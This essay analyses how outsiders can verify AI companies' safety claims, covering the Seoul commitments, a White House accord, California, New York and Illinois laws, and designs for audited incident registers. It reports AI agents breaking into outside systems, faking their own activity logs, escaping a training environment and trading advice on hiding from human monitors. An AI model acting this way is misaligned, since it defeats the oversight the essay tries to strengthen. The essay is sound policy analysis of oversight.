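The vague wording also made scoring harder. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of their judgements, compared with about half if they had awarded points at random at the same rate. Some companies also got full marks for labelling AI-made pictures and sound even though they had no models that produced either.

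Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The members may have kept their promises better, or they may have had more staff to write documents. To find out which, an outsider would have to compare the documents with what the companies did.

### Seoul and Google's late model card

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. They also promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

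Anyone can check whether a company published a framework on time, but the promise to stop is much harder to verify because each company sets its own thresholds and measures its own models. A company can also withdraw such a promise, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its separate pledge to pause.

The signatories had promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over that promise. Google opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a short document on its abilities, limits and safety tests, until 16 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and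 that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks.

The card undisputedly came about three weeks after the model, but the breach remains an allegation. Google had called the March version experimental, and the commitments do not say exactly when a company must publish its test results. This defence is weak if model cards are meant to inform people before they rely on a model, because an experimental model that anyone can use exposes them to the same risks. Still, a late card suggests only that Google kept its promise loosely, which is different from making a false statement. Google's score of 77% could not reflect the dispute, since Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three months before the release.

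The Future of Life Institute, the group led by Max Tegmark, asks independent experts to grade companies instead of counting disclosures. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, received a D or D−. Experts can lower a company's grade for breaking a promise, which a checklist of published policies can't capture, but readers have to trust the experts' judgement. Eleven months later Tegmark signed the statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", which is consistent with the index because a company can be the best of eight and still be unsafe.

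### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

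Amodei was not asking companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

- every leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have;
- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

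Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That weekend, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), four leading American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) endorsed a possible pause. Stock markets dipped that Monday, and critics were already questioning the companies' reasons for endorsing it.

Many of them pointed to money. Anthropic was about to file for a stock market listing that could raise $100 billion, while warning that its technology might be catastrophic. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". David Sacks, a White House adviser, had repeatedly dismissed calls for oversight as regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by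 the leading developers could preserve their lead. Businesses that use cheap Chinese models also had something to lose, because a slowdown might lead the government to restrict those models.

Others doubted the evaluators. Many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and some accept free use of the companies' models. Amodei had named METR as a possible evaluator, and sceptics objected to its financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

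Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expected these ties to grow if evaluators worked inside the companies. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he thought an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for $80,000 would eventually apply for one. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thought a voluntary version would be more like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed.

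A cooling-off period, like the one that Boeing's compliance consultant must observe, would reduce the problem of evaluators hoping for jobs, but it would not give them any power over a release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults.

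### Motive and record in the debate

The September debate is a rough test of how much distrust comes from a company's record and how much from its interests, because several companies with different records supported the same idea.

| Reason for doubt | Who gave it | Does it depend on past conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| A slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage | Sacks and Gurley | No |
| The proposals would help Anthropic's business | Baker and Karpf | No |
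| Evaluators are too close to the developers | Karpf and industry sceptics | Mostly not |
| Anthropic will revise its proposals if they get in its way | Karpf | Possibly |
| Meta's Oversight Board has been largely toothless | Olson | Yes, but at a different company |
| Altman and Musk, unlike Amodei, don't believe what they say | Karpf | Probably |

Most of these objections would apply even to a company with a spotless history. Karpf and Baker accepted that Amodei meant what he wrote, but neither concluded that people should simply follow his plan. For them, his sincerity did not settle whether his company should help write its own rules. Karpf distinguished Amodei from the other two chief executives, which suggests that reputation affected whom he believed, but it did not change Karpf's view of self-regulation.

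This is weak evidence about listeners in general because it comes from a handful of commentators, some with interests of their own. The companies were also proposing a policy, and it makes sense to ask who gains from a policy, whereas a denial that an incident happened is true or false whoever gains from it. The legislators who questioned OpenAI about its agents relied much more on what the company had previously left out.

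Critics can also question the motives of almost any company that supports a slowdown. They can say that a company in the lead wants to protect its position, or that one that has fallen behind wants time to catch up. Both objections may be right, but they don't help a listener decide which company to believe, since a similar objection can be made against any of them. Companies' track records can help because they differ.

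A bad record can even make a warning more believable. Amodei cited OpenAI's failure to contain its agents as part of his evidence that developers needed more time. Someone who had followed that incident might reasonably believe the industry's warning that its models were dangerous but doubt its offer to supervise them.

### What the polls measure

Public opinion of AI was already poor before the debate. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cited a Gallup survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said AI did more harm than good, a sharp rise from the previous year. Trust in how businesses use AI had also fallen after two years of gains. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI rarely or only sometimes.

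These questions are poor measures of belief in developers. A person may distrust a chatbot because it gets facts wrong, or dislike how an employer uses AI, without having a view on whether OpenAI reports its security incidents honestly. A Morning Consult survey from May 2026, in which only 12% of US adults called AI companies' leaders generally credible and trustworthy, came closer to measuring that belief. Even that question does not distinguish between believing a company's reassurances and believing its warnings. People who think the companies play down risks might have found Amodei's warning more credible than another company's claim that the risk was under control.

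A pollster could test this by showing a developer's warning to a random half of a sample and the same developer's reassurance to the other half, then asking each group how likely its statement was to be true.

Gioino suggests that companies lose trust just by talking about safety. Airlines had learned by the 1930s to keep any hint of danger out of their advertisements. Pan Am broke with this in the 1980s by advertising its security, and in 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland. Amodei explains the public's mood differently, saying the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised. Neither explanation is based on an experiment. The airline comparison also has an important limit, because airlines could stop advertising safety when regulators were certifying their planes.

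### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control, including monitoring their models for dangerous abilities and making sure the models don't break into other people's systems.

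| Promise | What outsiders could confirm for themselves | What they would need reports to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls during training and use | Whether the company has described any | Whether the controls work |
| An internal team to check the controls | Very little | What the team found and what the company fixed |
| An independent external auditor | Whether the company has named one | What the auditor examined and concluded |
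| An independent committee of the board | Who sits on it | Which problems reached it and how it responded |

The accord is not legally enforceable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*). Trump called it "morally binding". He argued that the companies had good reason to behave because they would suffer if something went wrong, and that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

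The companies' histories give this argument mixed support. Cruise lost its business after its crash, but Meta remained very profitable through a decade of penalties. Rivals also have a motive to expose each other's failures, and Musk had proposed that developers test one another's models before release. But rivals may prefer to be lenient if each expects to be tested in turn, and a scandal at one company can bring stricter rules for all of them.

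Mark Zuckerberg, whose company has been under privacy assessments for more than a decade, told reporters that the leaders had drafted the principles themselves. Amodei was more guarded than the president, saying that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

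The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by requiring an outside check on whether a company's controls work, but it does not specify who may do the checking. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of independence and no rule on conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might review controls it helped design, or agree to leave out the main risks. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from formal standards, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord.

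On 3 December the signatories and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until 31 December to hire external auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

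A deadline makes it easy to catch a company that does nothing, but it is less useful for catching one that hires a lenient auditor on time. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining how they had met each part of it. If the signatories did this and included the auditors' terms and main findings, outsiders could judge the quality of the audits.

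The day after the accord was signed, the FTC said it would investigate risks to consumers from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called this the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI agents.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

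OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely next word fragments. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

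Outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's figure because the company tests its models on its own unpublished code, so the figure is harder to check than it looks. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and pointed out that the companies' scores are not comparable because each uses different code. A model predicts tidy, repetitive code better than unusual code, whatever its general ability.

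A limit on ability would also reverse the usual incentive. Companies normally want their models to score well, and it is hard to inflate a model's score at predicting unseen text. Under a limit, a developer would want its model to score badly, which is easy to arrange by choosing harder text or testing a weaker version. An outside evaluator would therefore have to choose the text, keep it secret, and confirm that the model tested was the one the company was using.

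Even an honestly reported score could miss much of a model's ability. Kaplan compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same loss, near 0.904. They scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability because o1 had gained extra ability in later training. If developers limited only the early stage of training that perplexity measures, they might put more effort into the later stage, and Kaplan warned that this shift could be more dangerous. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but other researchers can test his objection on models whose weights are public. Kaplan also raised the idea of outside evaluators, which OpenAI's proposal had not mentioned.

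Altman and Brockman made one claim that an outsider could verify without agreeing on any measure. They wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, "at a real competitive cost". If the pause did put OpenAI at a disadvantage, it was a costly signal. OpenAI's computing records should show when the work stopped, how much of it stopped and when it resumed. OpenAI could let an independent engineer inspect those records and publish the dates, so that outsiders could judge the claim without relying on the company's reputation.

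## Commitments that outsiders can check

OpenAI's computing records could confirm its September pause only if someone outside the company could read them. Several laws and proposals now try to arrange access of this kind. Five questions help to judge how much a given check adds to a company's word:

- Which claim can it verify?
- Who chooses the checker?
- What may the checker see?
- What does a false statement cost?
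- Can the company change the terms alone?

### Claims that a checker can verify

No one can verify the statement "our model is safe". *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) explains why by comparing AI models with ordinary software. A program with 30 yes-or-no branches can run in more than a billion ways, so testers can try only a sample. Any conclusion about the rest depends on an assumption about how errors are spread, which testers can't check. Language models are even harder to test because people can type anything into them. Further training on fewer than 100 examples can also undo a model's safeguards. A good test result therefore applies only to the version tested and the attacks tried.

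Narrower claims are easier to check. Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that developers should make claims specific enough for others to prove false. Their proposals included outside audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, shared records of incidents, software that keeps an audit trail, and hardware that measures computing use precisely.

OpenAI says responders pause a model's activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm (The Next Web, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). An auditor with the alert log could check this by comparing the times of each alert and each pause.

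### Safety frameworks with legal force

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, now requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can sue if they don't. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

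*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the idea behind the law, which is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government verifies what they say. The statute does more to secure disclosure than verification. Developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the law gives that office no express power to inspect logs or test models. The report says that California needs stronger outside assessment and fuller information about serious incidents.

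A developer can also change its framework on its own. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so outsiders could rely for almost a month on a rule that no longer applies. Legislators could close this gap by requiring publication before a change takes effect. The default schedule for reporting internal risks is every three months, but in California the developer can set another reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

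SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis written shortly before the law passed, records that legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

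The ban is also limited to statements about catastrophic risk, meaning risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It might not apply to a developer that lied about a minor break-in.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two states define a critical safety incident the same way but set different deadlines.

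| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
| What the law promises the public | Yearly anonymised totals, from 2027 | Yearly anonymised totals, from 2028 | No regular publication |
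| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

When a reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Under the wording of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion that an incident occurred. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If the break-in had counted as a critical safety incident, a report would have been due by 15 August in New York and by 27 August in California. OpenAI told the Australian agency in the second week of September.

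Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Nolan gives the article's deadlines as 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe, but those deadlines come from a code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, according to The Next Web.

It is unsettled whether Article 55 applies to a model that a company has never released in Europe. OpenAI says the main model in the Hugging Face attack had never been released there. The company still sent the Commission a report about the German wiki, which suggests that a legal duty can lead a company to disclose information even when it is uncertain whether the duty applies. But the AI Office publishes nothing about such reports, so they do little to help the public judge the company's statements. They may help the Commission more, since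 it has been able to restrict or recall models on the European market since August.

### Whether US laws covered the 2026 incidents

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He wanted legislators to extend them so that the public would learn of the next incident, whichever company caused it. California likewise said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

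Johnston is clearly right about three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with model weights and loss of control of a model, require death or bodily injury. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Nobody has reported anything close to such harm in the 2026 incidents.

The fourth category, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's report on METR's investigation. They were taking a hacking test, which is arguably different from a test designed to elicit deception. The German wiki may qualify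 too, since agents there exchanged advice on hiding from human monitors.

OpenAI could reply that neither case showed a materially increased risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. That reading is reasonable, but a regulator could reasonably disagree, since an AI company's chief executive used the Hugging Face attack to argue that more capable agents might take over the internet. Johnston's statement therefore fairly describes how the state applied its law, but overstates what the text says. New York's law uses the same definition, so it will leave the same uncertainty.

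Legislators created much of this gap on purpose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that late amendments had limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

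| Incident | Deception of the developer | Would OpenAI's proposed definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents faked parts of their logs | Yes |
| German wiki | Agents shared advice on hiding from monitors | Probably not, since anyone could edit the site |
| Medicare portal | None reported | Probably |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | None reported | Probably |

OpenAI made this proposal two weeks before Reuters revealed the wiki incident, which staff had reportedly known about for weeks. The proposal's narrow definition would probably have excluded that incident, which critics soon accused OpenAI of keeping quiet. There may have been a good reason for the narrow definition, such as sparing officials thousands of trivial reports.

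A broader definition would still not give Johnston what he wants, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests in both states and the yearly summaries leave out the companies' names. A developer could report every incident to the state on time while telling the public that nothing had happened. The ban on false statements might apply to that public statement, but only if it concerned catastrophic risk or the developer's framework.

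### When a safety statement becomes a deception

Older consumer protection law covers many more statements. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a developer that advertises a safeguard it has never tested could break the law even if the safeguard turns out to work.

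A general statement such as "we take safety seriously" is hard to prosecute because, unlike a factual claim such as "no customer's data was exposed", it asserts little that anyone could disprove. Half-truths are harder to judge. OpenAI's September statement to Reuters left out the Medicare break-in, but no authority has found it deceptive. A case would depend on whether a reasonable customer would have taken the statement to mean that no similar break-in had occurred, and whether knowing the truth would have changed the customer's decisions.

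The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026 but confirmed this only on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Curi (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. The agency asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards, which together let investigators compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew on the same date. The FTC also planned to make executives testify.

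FTC enforcement does well on several of the five questions. The company does not choose the investigators, can't easily refuse them documents, and can't rewrite the law. But an investigation can take years, and the public may learn nothing until it ends. The law is also meant to protect consumers, so it fits advertising better than a letter to Congress or a technical report on an unreleased model.

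Penalties for false statements vary widely. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under its main statute. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion this way in 2019 for conduct that followed its 2012 settlement. State laws can punish a first deception more harshly, as Meta's $25 billion judgment in New Mexico shows. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. For a developer that sells to the public, these older laws may be a stronger reason to tell the truth than the new AI laws.

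### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has substantially complied with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

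The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Payment cannot depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Competent auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins expects many financial auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and many safety researchers to lack audit experience or enough independence.

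The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but they make it harder to return to an inconsistency later or to show a second expert what the first one found.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and state officials also get a redacted copy. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see it. A developer accused of hiding something would therefore decide, at least at first, which parts of the report officials can read.

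The audit also tests the developer against rules that the developer partly wrote, so a company with a lax safety framework can pass more easily than one with a strict framework. A clean report also might not show that the company had disclosed every incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version of the bill, tied the audit to the section on frameworks, risk summaries and false statements, and put incident reports in a separate section. Latham & Watkins describes the audit in the final law more broadly. An auditor who wanted to be useful would still search for unreported incidents, because they could reveal a false statement.

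### Levels of assurance

In a 2026 proposal for auditing frontier developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest labelling audits by how much confidence they justify. Their scale has four levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

The label would help readers compare reports that otherwise look alike. Illinois's law does not specify how hard an auditor must look for deception, so one clean report could rest on interviews and another on a search of the raw logs. How hard the auditor looks matters most for a company with a record of dishonesty. In the earlier numerical example, halving the auditor's catch rate more than doubled the chance that the distrusted company still had a hidden incident. A basic audit may be enough for a careless company that shares everything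 it has. If a court has found that a company concealed evidence, its regulator should ask for an audit level designed to withstand concealment.

Higher levels also have drawbacks. An auditor with continuous access could leak model weights or attack methods, and thieves would have one more organisation to target. The expense would also burden small developers more than large ones. A government could reasonably reserve the top levels for the companies with the most capable models or the worst records.

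### Employees as checkers

Employees see evidence before any auditor does, and the company can't choose which of them notice a problem. SB 53 therefore bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

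The law's special protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but an engineer who came across agents' messages while fixing a server might not. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but it may not help someone whose employer has done something dangerous but legal. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, although contractors may run the tests that go wrong, as Irregular did for Anthropic. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised these late changes for narrowing eligibility.

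New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's statute already requires an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates for the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for directors, although the firm lists all three as ways Illinois goes beyond California.

Protections for employees who contradict the company can make its denials more believable even if nobody uses them. If staff can speak safely, their silence is some evidence that the company told the truth. But the evidence is weak if the protections cover few employees, or if only a small team knows the relevant facts and its members own valuable shares that give them a reason to stay silent.

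### Evaluators who depend on permission

David Krueger objects that groups such as METR can study a company only as long as it lets them. "Their access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion," he told Nolan, adding that they want to stay on good terms with the company. The Hugging Face investigators had admitted feeling some of this pressure. Krueger proposed "dozens of properly independent people" with as much time and access as they needed.

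A company's choice of evaluators can skew published reports even if no one is dishonest. Suppose ten evaluators would each write a fair report, and the company invites back the five whose reports were mildest. Readers would soon see mostly mild reports, all of them sincere. Standing access of the kind Anthropic promised in September would reduce this effect if the company gave up the power to end that access. A multi-year contract that only a court or regulator could cancel would be more convincing than a promise.

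Future jobs create a similar dependence. *Trust but Verify* lists its contributors' later employers, which is good practice. One member of its writing group had moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and a third contributor to the California office that receives incident reports. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, though they aren't evidence of bias in the report.

Public funding would protect evaluators' income but not their access, so a law would need to provide both. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its new AI office, and Illinois will do something similar. Either state could use such a levy to pay evaluators and let the regulator assign them to companies.

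An experiment in another industry supports this design. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Factory emissions are also easier to remeasure than an AI model's behaviour.

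Letting a regulator appoint evaluators brings different risks. A government may want lenient evaluators if it hopes to attract AI companies, or harsh ones if it has quarrelled with a particular company, as the Trump administration has with Anthropic. Lawmakers could limit both risks by choosing evaluators at random from a list of qualified candidates and publishing their findings on a fixed date.

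### Costly signals from AI companies

A company that wants to be believed can also do more than the law requires. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, distinguished four types of costly signal and applied the idea to AI companies. It described Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude as such a signal, because the company gave up a chance to reach the market first. Toner was then a director of OpenAI, which benefited from reaching the market first.

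Delaying a model costs a company money, but outsiders need to know that the delay happened and why. When Anthropic delayed Claude, they had mainly the company's word for when the model was ready and what the company did with the extra time. A company might delay a model because it is unreliable or expensive to run, and later call the delay caution. Dated test results, held by an outside evaluator from the start, would make the company's explanation much easier to believe.

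An act is weaker evidence of a developer's character once the law requires it. An AI developer that hires a demanding auditor in 2026 is doing something a company with secrets would avoid. From 2028, Illinois will require an audit of every large developer, so hiring an auditor will show little about character. Trust researchers similarly found that people were more impressed by those who volunteered for controls than by those who had controls imposed on them. A developer could still distinguish itself by giving Illinois officials the unredacted report or by letting the state choose the auditor, because either act would do little harm to an honest company but could ruin a dishonest one.

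### "We have disclosed every serious incident"

This denial is important but hard to verify, because outsiders couldn't see the thing in question even if it existed. A developer could make the denial more believable by making a commitment with the following parts.

A commitment that outsiders can check would start with a definition of "serious incident" that the company does not control. The definition could include any case in which a model acts without permission on a system outside its assigned environment, or hides its actions from the company's monitoring, whether or not anybody is hurt. That would cover every incident in the table above. A regulator would control the wording and announce any change six months ahead, so the company could not narrow the definition in response to an incident.

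The developer would then keep a register and enter each incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred. It would immediately publish the number of entries and the date it discovered each incident, but could withhold details while a flaw remained open to attack. For each withheld entry, it would publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's text. Changing the text would change the code, so once the details were published, readers could confirm that the company had not rewritten them.

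The register contains only what the company wrote down, so an auditor assigned by the regulator would look for what the company left out, first by comparing the logs with computing records. If the company's chips had been busy for 1 million hours and its logs accounted for 970,000, the company would have to explain the other 30,000.

An auditor needs software that searches the logs of every run, and some way to know how often the software misses something, because reading a random sample would not be enough. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

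A second team could measure how often the search catches incidents by planting 20 realistic test incidents in the logs without telling the first team. If the search caught all 20, the auditor could be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of incidents like them, because a search with a lower rate would find all 20 less than 5% of the time. In the earlier example, a clean audit of the distrusted company was as reassuring as the trusted company's denial alone when the search caught about this share of incidents, or six in seven.

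A senior executive would sign the statement every quarter and face personal penalties for knowingly signing a false one, as Meta's executives do for privacy. Fines would rise with revenue. Any employee or contractor could take evidence directly to the auditor.

The commitment could still fail because the planted incidents would resemble problems that people had already imagined, so the 86% would not apply to subtler ones. The agents on the German wiki, for example, wrote on a page that anyone could edit, which a search for break-ins might have missed. Newer models may also be harder to search. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its model Astra revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

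A dishonest company could run risky tests on rented machines that the auditor did not know about, and its computing records would still appear complete. A careless company could do the same by accident through a contractor. The broad definition might produce thousands of trivial entries, and a grave one could go unnoticed among them. The regulator could sort entries by severity, but that would give the company a reason to argue for the lowest category.

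The public would also have to trust the auditor and the regulator. They could earn some of that trust by publishing the number of planted incidents, the number caught and the number of computing hours that nobody could explain. The company could then credibly make a more modest claim, that it had disclosed every serious incident found by a search that covered the logs for 97% of its known computing and caught all 20 planted incidents.
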